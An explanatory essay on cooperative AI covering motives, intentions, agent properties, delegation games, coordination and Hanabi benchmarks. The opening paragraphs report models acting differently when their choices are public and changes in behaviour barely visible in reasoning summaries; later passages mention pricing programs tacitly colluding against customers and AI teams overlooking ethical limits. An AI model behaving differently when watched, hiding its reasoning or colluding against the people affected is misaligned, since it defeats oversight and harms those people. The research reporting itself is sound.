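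GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits when its choices were public. It also often accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", even though the descriptions differed only in that word. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence of a terminal concern for partners that seem close to the model itself, because the wording didn't change what the model stood to gain. They found a similar mixture of motives in GLM 5.3. Claude Fable 5.1 valued the other model's credits as much as its own with nearly every partner, and making its choices public had little effect, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental.

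If cooperativeness is defined by motives, Fable looks the most cooperative of the three. But even Fable began to favour copies of itself when told that the evaluation would run many times and that the model's average credits would count. Perrault and Wilder stress that framing can dramatically change how current models behave, and that their results may not carry over to other settings. The difference between "continuation" and "fork" may reflect a guess about what the prompt was meant to elicit. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably settle this, since some of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes in behaviour barely showed in the summaries of its reasoning.

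### Intentions

One can also ask whether an agent meant to bring about a particular benefit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention formally in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Under their definitions, an agent intends an action if it had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to be better by its own utility function. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome.

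Suppose Bill gives Rose his blue cap. To test whether he intended her gain, imagine that she was going to get a blue cap anyway. If Bill would then have kept his, he intended her gain. If he would still have given it to her, because he wants her to return the favour next time, he intended to get the favour in return and her gain was a side effect.

The rough test fails when an agent has two aims, either of which would be enough to make it act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would have planted it for either death alone, so the rough test implies that he intended neither. Their full definition instead uses the smallest set of outcomes that, once secured, would leave him no reason to plant it. The same problem arises when an agent wants to help two partners at once.

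Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also propose giving no praise for a good outcome that the agent didn't intend. By this standard, the always-cooperator in the tournament deserves no credit for its 85 points, because it follows a fixed rule and has no utility function, so it doesn't intend anything. People may well judge machines this way. A Stanford project funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation starts from the hypothesis that people's judgments of helping depend partly on what an agent's actions reveal about its intentions. Another of the foundation's grants funds work by Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman that focuses on outcomes instead, so that competence in promoting others' welfare counts as well as regard for it. An agent that meant well but couldn't negotiate would do badly on such a measure.

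Intention is even harder to establish in groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. A fisherman who had good reason to expect the others to overfish deserves little blame, because holding back would probably have changed nothing. Considered as a single agent, the fishermen are almost wholly to blame, since together they could have saved the stock. The paper leaves open how to divide that blame among them.

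Halpern's later project for the foundation, which ran from 2023 to 2025, aimed to define collective intent as well. The foundation describes collective intent as a prerequisite for cooperation towards a joint objective, and says it must build on beliefs about what the other agent intends and will do. Two copiers don't meet this condition. They cooperate in all five rounds and earn 15 each, which is a joint gain of the kind that the founding definition of cooperative AI describes, but they have no beliefs about each other and so no collective intent.

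### Capability and propensity

A capability is something an agent can do, and a propensity is a tendency to do one thing rather than another. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (Tilli, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) uses deception to illustrate the difference. One agent may be able to deceive but never do it, while another may never deceive because it isn't skilled enough. Both would pass a test that only counted lies, but the second agent's honesty is reliable only while it lacks the skill.

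Failures to cooperate are ambiguous in the same way. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied agents that could help others at no loss to themselves and were explicitly told to do so. An agent that still didn't help might have misunderstood the task, or it might have understood and withheld help, so a developer who saw only the poor result would not know how to fix it. According to a summary published by MATS, a research training programme, the researchers separated the two kinds of failure by automating one side of the agents' communication. Explicit protocols doubled the performance of models with low competence, while tiny incentives to share improved the performance of models that were weak at cooperating.

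Tilli's own approach is to break cooperative behaviour down into separate properties. Researchers would then study how each property affects the outcome of an interaction, and how far a given agent has it. She prefers this partly because she thinks cooperative play in simple games is weak evidence about real settings. Her list grew out of a workshop at a summer retreat in 2025 and has five clusters:

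| Cluster | Some of the questions it covers |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Will the agent help others at a material cost to itself? Does it mind others doing well? |
| Modelling itself and others | Can it predict how others will respond? Can it tell whom to trust? |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep commitments when they become costly? Can it deceive or threaten? |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Does it recognise and follow norms? Does it penalise others who break them? |
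| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Does it look for Pareto improvements? How easily can others exploit it? |

The list includes both trustworthiness and coerciveness, and Tilli does not claim that any of the properties is desirable. Whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. An agent that always cooperates does well against a copier but gets nothing against a defector. Persuasiveness can help two sides find a deal or help one side cheat the other. An agent that penalises rule-breakers will uphold bad rules as firmly as good ones. Tilli adds that developers have strong financial reasons to build agents with some of these properties whether or not anyone approves, so it may be more useful to ask how to limit the risks.

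Some of the properties will need to be split further. An agent may follow a norm to avoid punishment, or follow it without considering punishment at all. This difference is close to Perrault and Wilder's distinction between instrumental and terminal motives. An agent may also show a property in one group but not in another. A 2026 version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, therefore adds "interactive properties", which appear only in relation to other agents.

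A profile like this is more informative than a single score, but it doesn't determine which agent is more cooperative, because someone still has to decide how much each property matters. Tilli also leaves open whether past analysis would become obsolete if an important property turned out to be missing from the list or misunderstood.

### Would anyone use an altruist?

The foundation's course raises a practical objection to defining a cooperative agent as an altruistic one. It asks students whether they would choose an assistant that always prioritises the common good or one that prioritises what is best for them. It suggests that most people and companies would want an assistant that negotiates good deals for them and protects their interests. If so, a purely altruistic agent might have no users, even if it were very cooperative.

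The tournament supports part of this objection. If two users each choose the always-cooperator from the three agents to play five rounds for them, they get 15 each, but either could get 25 by switching to the defector. Users who care about their own results would soon switch.

Perrault and Wilder's experiment doesn't show that people would accept generosity from an agent that was spending their money. Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial product, gave credits away in the experiment's fictitious economy, but no user stood to lose anything when it did.

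The objection is much weaker against cooperative agents that aren't altruists. If both users choose the copier, they again get 15 each, and neither gains by switching, since the defector would earn only 9 and the always-cooperator the same 15. So a user who only wants a good deal can have a reason to choose an agent that cooperates. This depends on which other agents are available, though, because one that copied until the last round and then defected would get 17 against a copier.

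It also depends on what other people have already chosen. If two users both have defectors, each gets 5, and if only one of them switches to a copier, that user gets 4. AI companies may face a similar problem. The course asks students why companies would need outside pressure and agreements with one another before they trained their agents to dislike unequal outcomes. If customers prefer the hardest bargainer, the first company to offer a gentler agent could lose them, even if everyone would be better off once all the companies had done the same.

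## How does cooperative AI differ from alignment?

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the aim of alignment research as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The main argument for a separate field of cooperative AI is that achieving this wouldn't guarantee cooperation. Two AI systems can each serve their own principal perfectly and still leave both principals worse off than they could have been.

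### Vertical and horizontal problems

Dafoe and colleagues separate the two fields by whose preferences have priority. Alignment is usually what they call a "vertical" problem, with one principal and one agent, where the principal's wishes come first. In a "horizontal" problem, there are several principals and all their preferences count. An email assistant that sends an angry reply its user would never have sent has a vertical problem. If it exchanges forty messages with somebody else's assistant and they still miss a meeting time that would have suited both users, the problem is horizontal.

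Cooperative AI also takes the parties' basic preferences as given. An alignment researcher whose machine has the wrong goals tries to change them or, failing that, to keep the machine under control. A researcher in cooperative AI accepts that Bill wants Rose's red cap and Rose wants Bill's blue one, and looks for a way to get them to swap. Dafoe and colleagues think that alignment researchers emphasize control and give too little attention to bargaining, trust, commitment and believable communication.

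The two kinds of problem overlap. A person and an AI system can be treated as two players in a game, as they are in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an alignment method. If alignment succeeds, the two have pure common interest. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as an edge case of cooperation, so on their account successful alignment is a special case of cooperation. They also expect people to delegate more and more cooperation to machines, as when self-driving cars coordinate on behalf of their passengers. Vertical and horizontal problems will then occur together.

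### Two loyal assistants

Suppose Bill and Rose each hand the decision about the caps to an assistant that pursues exactly its user's goals. Defecting still dominates, so both assistants defect, and each user gets 1 although both could have had 3.

Neither assistant has disobeyed, misunderstood or miscalculated. Both are already aligned, so more alignment work on either would achieve nothing. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* makes the same claim about much higher stakes, saying that failures of cooperation could be catastrophic "even among aligned AI agents".

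The argument needs three conditions. Each assistant must be aligned with one user rather than with both. The payoffs must include everything the users care about, so if Bill would feel bad about leaving Rose without a cap, the table is wrong and the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma. And the assistants must have no way to make a binding deal and no future rounds, since either can give a loyal assistant a reason to cooperate. For example, Bill's assistant would make the conditional promise described earlier if it could, because Bill would then get 3 instead of 1. The example therefore proves that alignment with individual users isn't sufficient for a good outcome, but not that aligned assistants will usually fail.

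Someone who thinks alignment is the main problem can build on this by arguing that the assistants lack only skill at making deals, and that developers will supply that skill anyway because users want assistants that get them good deals.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, dispute the idea that greater capability will eventually bring cooperation, as it brought better reasoning and coding. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, prices surge, and hundreds of people can't get dinner although fully booked restaurants have empty tables. This happens even though every system does its own job well. Trivedi and colleagues argue that more capable systems may make the problem worse,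 because the harder a system exploits other people's habits, the sooner those people change them.

The restaurant example is invented, and their real cases don't all support the same point. In one, pricing programs learned to charge more than a competitive market would allow, without communicating explicitly. This benefited the sellers, so if the programs failed anyone, it was the customers, and the problem was too much cooperation among the sellers.

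### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates alignment from capability mathematically. In its opening example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but if both cars take the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get stuck in congestion.

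The first passenger, however, would have preferred the beach route for its view. The jam on the autobahn gives the passengers payoffs of 2 and 3, but they would have got 4 and 6 if the first car alone had gone along the beach. Sourbut and colleagues call it a control problem when a car doesn't do what its passenger wants, and a cooperation problem when the cars get in each other's way. Either problem can come from alignment or from capabilities. A car may take the wrong road because it has the wrong goal or because it is bad at planning routes, and two cars may get in each other's way because their goals clash or because they can't communicate.

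A delegation game has *n* principals and *n* agents, paired one to one, and only the agents act. Each combination of their strategies gives agent *i* a payoff *u*ᵢ and principal *i* a payoff *û*ᵢ, and the two payoffs may differ. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

**Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. The raw numbers won't do, because doubling all of Bill's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, leaves his preferences unchanged. So one first subtracts a central value *c* and divides by an overall size *m*. In the paper's experiments, *c* is the average payoff over all outcomes, and *m* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from it. For Bill, *c* is 2.25 and *m* is about 3.84. Writing *ν*(*u*) for the rescaled payoffs and double bars for the same measure of size,

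IAᵢ = 1 − ½ ‖*ν*(*û*ᵢ) − *ν*(*u*ᵢ)‖.

The result is 1 if agent and principal have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.

**Individual capability** is 1 − *ε*ᵢ, where *ε*ᵢ measures how far the agent falls short of its best reply to what the others do. An agent with a capability of 0.9 gets nine tenths of the way from its worst available reply to its best.

**Collective alignment** compares the agents with one another. It measures how far each of them is from an imaginary agent that wants only the highest total:

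CA = 1 − Σ (*m*ᵢ / Σ*m*ⱼ) × ‖*μ* − *ν*(*u*ᵢ)‖, where *μ* = Σ(*u*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / Σ*m*ᵢ.

Agents with stronger preferences have a larger *m*, so they count for more. The result is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences.

**Collective capability** measures how well the agents overcome their differences. Let *w** be the highest average payoff the agents could reach, *w*₀ the lowest in any Nash equilibrium, and *w*_ε the lowest in any equilibrium that allows for mistakes of size *ε*. Collective capability is *δ* if the agents achieve an average payoff of at least *w*_ε + *δ*(*w** − *w*₀). The score doesn't depend on whether they do this through promises, conversation, institutions or some other means.

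The table applies these definitions to the caps by comparing two loyal assistants with two that each try to maximise the total for both users.

| | Loyal assistants | Assistants that pursue the total |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 | 0.45 |
| Individual capability | 1 | 1 |
| Collective alignment | 0.08 | 1 |
| Collective capability | 0 | Makes no difference |
| Average payoff to the users | 1 | 3 |

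Loyal assistants with a collective capability of 1 would also get their users 3 each, since the definition requires an average of at least 1 + 2*δ*. However, under a literal reading of the definition, an assistant that cooperates in this game has an individual capability of 0, because cooperating is the worse of its two replies. So one has to test individual capability with the assistants acting separately, as Sourbut and colleagues do when they estimate it from observations.

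Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. With hats marking the principals' quantities, the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the one they get satisfies

*ŵ** − *ŵ* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*_ε) + (1 − CC)(*w** − *w*₀)] + *R*.

The term with IA covers losses from agents that have the wrong goals. The terms inside the square brackets cover losses from individual mistakes and from failing to work together. *K* depends on how size is measured, and *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. The remainder, *R*, appears when that conversion rate differs from pair to pair and disappears if the agents are perfectly aligned with one another. For Bill and Rose's loyal assistants, the limit reduces to 2(1 − CC). With no collective capability, it is 2, which equals the users' loss.

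Collective alignment also limits the gap between the best achievable average and the ideal, which is the average if every party got its favourite outcome at once. For Bill and Rose, the ideal is 5 each, but the best they can do is 3 each.

Bill and Rose's assistants lose 2 points out of a possible range of 5 with the caps, but Sourbut and colleagues also prove that with other payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, perfectly aligned and individually perfect agents can lose almost the entire range. Making the agents' preferences more alike doesn't guarantee a better result. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number, and a player gains slightly by naming a number just below the other's. As the number of options grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches the whole range.

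Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes, but both claims need qualifying. Perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. They prove that guaranteeing the highest average also requires the conversion rates to match. Perfect individual alignment isn't always necessary either, since the users in the right-hand column of the table do best with assistants that score 0.45. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it gives only an upper limit on losses. That limit is useless here because it allows an average loss of more than 7 points in a game where the worst outcome is only 2 points below the best.

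### What the experiments found

To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games. In one experiment, they held three of the measures at 0.9 and raised the fourth step by step, with 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Low collective alignment also limited the principals' payoff even when everything else was nearly ideal. The general pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the theorem's limits became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

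None of these games involved an AI system. The researchers built the payoffs to have the chosen degree of alignment, then averaged over the outcomes that fitted the chosen capabilities, so the principals' payoffs were almost guaranteed to rise. The relative sizes of the effects are more informative, but they also depend on how the researchers generated the games.

A further experiment tested whether an observer who sees only some of the play could estimate the four measures. In 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was far easier to estimate than capabilities. To estimate capabilities, an observer has to compare what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and the agents may never reveal the alternatives. The observer also has to see the agents act both alone and together, so testing assistants only one at a time shows nothing about their collective capability.

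### Whose preferences are "given"?

Developers can train an assistant to care about fairness or the other side's welfare. That changes its preferences, which cooperative AI supposedly takes as given. If such training belongs to cooperative AI, the boundary that Dafoe and colleagues drew seems wrong.

Delegation games suggest a good reply because they separate the principals' preferences, *û*, from the agents' preferences, *u*. A researcher must take the principals' preferences as given but may design the agents' preferences to serve them, just as one may write a contract or set up a reputation system. Dafoe and colleagues wrote only of the preferences of "agents", so this distinction amends their definition rather than interpreting it.

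However, training an assistant in this way makes it partly misaligned with its own user. To cooperate regardless of what Rose's assistant does, Bill's assistant must give Rose's payoff more than two thirds of the weight it gives Bill's. Even at two thirds, its individual alignment with Bill is only about 0.64.

Bill would also have a reason to refuse it, because a loyal assistant on Rose's side would exploit it, as the defector exploited the always-cooperator in the tournament. So choosing an assistant is the same prisoner's dilemma as choosing what to do with the cap. Sourbut and colleagues say they don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents.

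It therefore matters who does the choosing. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well among others, from that of a planner, who wants a whole population to do well. A user comparing products has the first perspective. A regulator, or a company that sells assistants to both Bill and Rose, could take the second and use the tools of alignment to make every assistant care about both sides, which would be a horizontal solution.

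### An AI aligned with everyone

The strongest argument against treating cooperation as a separate problem is that perhaps assistants shouldn't be aligned with individual users at all, given how well the assistants that pursue the total do. An AI system aligned with humanity as a whole would care about Bill and Rose alike, and two such systems would have the same goal and no reason to defect. The two-assistants example doesn't answer this argument, because it assumes that each assistant has a different principal.

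It depends on the systems having the same goal. Two companies that each tried to align a system with humanity would probably get different results, and the traveller's dilemma shows that even a tiny difference can be disastrous in a suitably constructed game. Even with identical goals, two systems can face several equilibria and be unable to tell which one the other expects. An optimist can fairly answer that these are worst cases, and that in the random games the principals did better the more the agents had in common.

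The deeper difficulty is determining what "humanity as a whole" wants. Adding up Bill's and Rose's payoffs requires assuming that their points are worth the same. No such payoff table exists for several billion people who disagree about religion, family and justice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several reasons for doubt: social choice theory shows that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement, people's values change, and AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them.

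Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, want researchers to stop looking for one set of values. They trace the search to the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on a single ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal based on this assumption, would have an AI system pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues consider the axiom optional and doubtful, pointing to disagreements that seem to persist despite more education, information and time to think.

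Leibo and colleagues would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with an older one, "How can we live together?" In their view, societies hold together through conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, without agreement on basic values. Members of opposing parties, for example, can pass laws together if they follow the legislature's rules. They think AI systems should likewise behave appropriately for their setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps write comedy but unacceptable from one that handles technical support. Leibo and colleagues would let communities adjust the norms for the systems they use, keep those norms open to revision, and spread authority over many overlapping bodies.

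This is a horizontal question. Two of the paper's six authors, Leibo and Vezhnevets, also co-wrote the 2026 reservation-systems paper, and Leibo co-wrote the founding paper.

Defenders of alignment have good replies. The axiom concerns ideal conditions, which nobody has ever observed, so the persistence of real disagreements doesn't refute it. Alignment also doesn't have to assume one set of values. Großmann reports a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling (2025) to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, but he objects that someone then has to define a fair process.

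The hardest question for Leibo and colleagues, which they raise themselves, is what happens when an AI system is powerful enough to ignore courts and sanctions. They answer that institutions should keep any one party from gaining that much power, but they don't show that this is achievable. Institutions also need agents that do what their principals have agreed to, so the vertical problem of aligning an agent with its principal remains. Leibo and colleagues' quilt argument is a better objection to aligning AI with humanity as a whole than to aligning an assistant with its user.

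### Is cooperation a part of alignment?

Some researchers would put all of cooperative AI under alignment. The definition in *AI Alignment* is broad enough to allow this, since people presumably value avoiding pointless conflict. The paper doesn't name cooperation among its four main objectives (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality), although ethicality could include it. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) goes further, calling alignment "a dynamic and social process" and treating groupthink and blurred responsibility among AI agents as alignment risks.

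*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. The researchers compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams achieved the business goals better but followed the ethical specifications less well. Agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, concludes that alignment research must move beyond single agents.

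However, the teams worked towards a common goal, so this was closer to a vertical problem with many agents at the bottom, with no conflict between principals like Bill and Rose. The experiment is evidence that alignment doesn't automatically carry over from members to a team, but it provides little evidence about mixed motives.

The same caution applies to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which reports that social pressure can push individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state. According to Großmann, "aligned" in that study means an agent follows its own default position. A population that abandons its default opinion has therefore not necessarily missed a gain.

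"Collective alignment" has become a common term for what the alignment of individual agents leaves out, but it has more than one meaning. Sourbut and colleagues use it for the similarity of the agents' preferences. According to Großmann, Hung and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that interacting agents remain aligned as a group. Pricing programs that all aim for high prices could score 1 on the first measure while acting as a group against their customers' interests. *What is Cooperative AI?*, the first unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, introduces the term alongside the point that alignment may not be enough when there are several agents.

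If "alignment" also covers how groups behave, the claim that it includes cooperation is hard to dispute but less useful. Großmann warns that misalignment can become a catch-all explanation for failure if people infer it from bad outcomes. He would set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. By that standard, Bill's loyal assistant was aligned, and calling it misaligned because Bill got only 1 would hide the cause. Retraining might help a car that ignores its passenger, but two cars that serve their passengers faithfully and still block each other may need a traffic rule.

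Großmann also argues that collective alignment only moves the problem from individual agents to groups. Suppose two rival companies each align all their own agents as a group. The two groups can then face each other with the payoffs in Bill and Rose's table and both defect, even though each is perfectly aligned with its own company.

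## How does cooperation differ from coordination and teamwork?

Bill and Rose miss a joint gain because each does better by keeping the cap, whatever the other does. Two agents can also miss a joint gain when neither would profit by letting the other down. Each may not know what the other wants or will do, or which of several good arrangements to settle on. Researchers usually call these coordination problems, and much of the technical literature on agents described as "cooperative" deals only with them.

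### What stops the players

Ignorance is the easiest obstacle to remove. In an example adapted from Dafoe and colleagues, two researchers, Bill and Rose, each choose a problem to work on. Bill prefers problem C whatever Rose does, while Rose just wants to work on the same problem as Bill. If she doesn't know his preference, she may choose problem D, and both lose. Once she knows it, she chooses C. In the prisoner's dilemma, learning the other player's preferences doesn't change what either player chooses.

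In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each hunter gets 1 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare is worth 0 whatever the other does. There are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both hunters prefer the first. But if a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, the expected payoff from hunting stag is *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which is more than 0 only if *p* is above 6/11, or about 55%. Two hunters who each think there is a 50% chance that the other will hunt stag will therefore both hunt hare.

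The hunters lack trust, meaning confidence about what the other will do, and talking can supply it. A hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag, and one who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by lying, since hare is worth 0 whatever the other hunter does. But if Bill announces that he will hand over his cap, Rose has no reason to believe him, because he does better by breaking his word.

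Bach or Stravinsky adds a conflict of interest. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's version, they get 2 and 1 if both choose Bach, 1 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 each if they split up. They must choose without communicating, and if each goes to the concert they prefer, both get nothing. The game also has an equilibrium in which each friend chooses at random, with a 2/3 chance of picking their own favourite. They then meet only 4/9 of the time and get an average payoff of 2/3 each, which is less than the 1 that either would get from meeting at the other's favourite.

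| Game | Equilibria without random choice | What stops the players | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Each gains by defecting | Binding promises, repeated play |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag, or both hunt hare | Doubt about what the other will do | An announcement |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Both choose Bach, or both choose Stravinsky | Each prefers a different equilibrium | A rule for choosing, such as a coin toss |

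The foundation calls Bach or Stravinsky a coordination game, which is the standard label, but it is also a mixed-motive setting. Talking is less reliable here than in the stag hunt because each friend has a reason to insist on the concert they prefer. Dafoe and colleagues make this point about Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce that they will drive straight, but the other can pretend not to hear.

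The founding definition of cooperative AI covers all three games in the table, because each offers gains that the players may miss. Coordination is therefore part of cooperation in this usage. The distinction still matters for interpreting results. A completely selfish agent that predicts others well will hunt stag with a partner who hunts stag, but it will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so its success in the stag hunt is no evidence that it would give up anything in the prisoner's dilemma.

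### One reward for everybody

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn in a shared environment. Researchers call the setting "fully cooperative" if all the agents receive the same reward, and they usually describe it as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines a Dec-POMDP roughly as follows.

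At each time *t*, the world is in some state *s*. Each agent *i* receives an observation, which may show only part of that state. Its policy, *π*ᵢ, gives a probability for each possible action, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agents' actions together, **a**, move the world to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, **a**). All the agents then receive the same reward, *r*ₜ, which depends on the state and on what they all did. Their goal is to find policies that maximise

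*J* = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*ₜ],

the total reward they can expect. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The process is "decentralised" because each agent acts on its own observations, and "partially observable" because those observations may leave something out.

The reward *r*ₜ has no subscript *i* because the whole team shares one reward function, whereas Nash's definition of a game gave each player a separate payoff function. An agent can't raise its own reward at the others' expense, so defection is impossible. Nobody has to choose a measure of joint welfare either, because whatever is best for one agent is best for all. The problem is still hard because each agent has to act without seeing everything its teammates see.

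The founding definition covers pure common interest, so it includes research on agents that share rewards. But the results may not carry over to mixed-motive settings, where agents' interests partly conflict. An agent trained only on shared rewards has never had a partner that could gain by misleading it. It may have learned to act on every message it receives, which is sensible within the team but dangerous when the sender serves someone else's interests.

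### Strangers on the same team

Agents that train together can develop habits that make no sense to anyone else. Two lines of research on this problem have long tested agents with partners they haven't met.

The older one is ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues proposed as a formal challenge in 2010. The challenge is to build an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with "previously unknown teammates" on a task to which each of them can contribute. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a football match among strangers. The agent can't agree roles or practise with its teammates beforehand, and it can't reprogram them. It has to work out what they are like, often by comparing their behaviour with a set of known types, and adapt.

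Mirsky and colleagues also assume that teammates share a common objective. Teammates may have individual objectives too, provided that these don't conflict with the common task. For example, forwards may get a bonus for goals and midfielders for assists, but each player must still always act for the team. A forward who takes a poor shot to earn the bonus, when a pass would serve the team better, falls outside ad hoc teamwork. The assumption therefore roughly amounts to excluding social dilemmas within the team.

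Hu and colleagues introduced the related problem of zero-shot coordination and illustrated it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they get 1 point, and otherwise nothing. With no way to tell the levers apart, they can only choose at random, so they expect 0.1 points. Now suppose matching on one particular lever earns 0.9 points instead of 1. If the strangers choose at random among the other nine, they will match only one time in nine and expect about 0.11 points. They do much better by both pulling the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

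Agents trained by self-play, meaning by playing with copies of themselves, miss this solution. They agree on one of the 1-point levers during training, then fail with an independently trained partner that has settled on a different one. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, trains an agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable features of the game, such as the nine equal levers, are randomly relabelled. If *φ* is one such relabelling, the method looks for the policies that maximise

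E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))],

averaged over all the relabellings. A habit that depends on an arbitrary label no longer earns anything, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

But people often coordinate using labels. If one of the levers were red, most people would probably pull it. Zero-shot coordination deliberately leaves out such shared clues.

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination also differ in what they assume about partners. According to Hu and colleagues, an ad hoc teammate usually learns about the others during play and should cope with many kinds of team. A zero-shot agent has no time to learn, but it can assume that its partner was also designed to work with strangers. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which everyone has the same reward. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) notes disagreement over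 how to formulate zero-shot coordination precisely.

### The Hanabi experiment

Researchers often test agents on the card game Hanabi. Players work together to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players can use a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in someone else's hand. The team loses after three wrongly played cards.

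Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with an existing self-play method, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. They then paired every agent with every other for 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with but 2.52 with the others. For instance, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took this as an instruction to play the second.

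Other-play, which shuffled the colours separately for each agent during training, raised the score with independently trained partners to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, without other-play, raised it more, to 17.65. Combining the two gave the best score, 22.07, so shuffling the colours accounts for only part of that result.

The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of those games, respectively. The sample is small, and Hu and colleagues call the result preliminary. They report that a hand-coded agent in earlier research averaged about 15 with people, so other-play didn't clearly beat an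 agent designed for human partners.

The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but this high score didn't carry over to play with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reports the same pattern in other research, along with a study in which people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to learning ones even though their scores were similar.

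### Where the tests stand

By 2025, specialist programs could average 24.61 points in Hanabi with familiar partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still call play with unfamiliar people "unsolved". To make testing cheaper, they trained stand-ins for human players on more than 147,000 games from a public website. In the two-player game, the best method they tried scored 21.04 with these stand-ins, close to the 22.76 the stand-ins scored with each other. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, scored 5.43, or 9.91 when the prompt included the conventions of the website's players.

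These scores aren't directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' because a team that loses all its lives scores 0 here but kept its points in the 2020 experiment. The stand-ins were also trained on games by players who all followed one family of conventions, so an agent that does well with the stand-ins may not do well with a beginner. Dizdarević and colleagues say the final test has to be play with real people.

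Language models seem to work together more easily than self-play agents do. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them at Hanabi. The best, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. A team of one Grok 3 Mini agent and weaker o4-mini agents scored between teams made up of only one of the models, and its score didn't collapse as the self-play agents' scores had in 2020. That finding comes from only one pair of models, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

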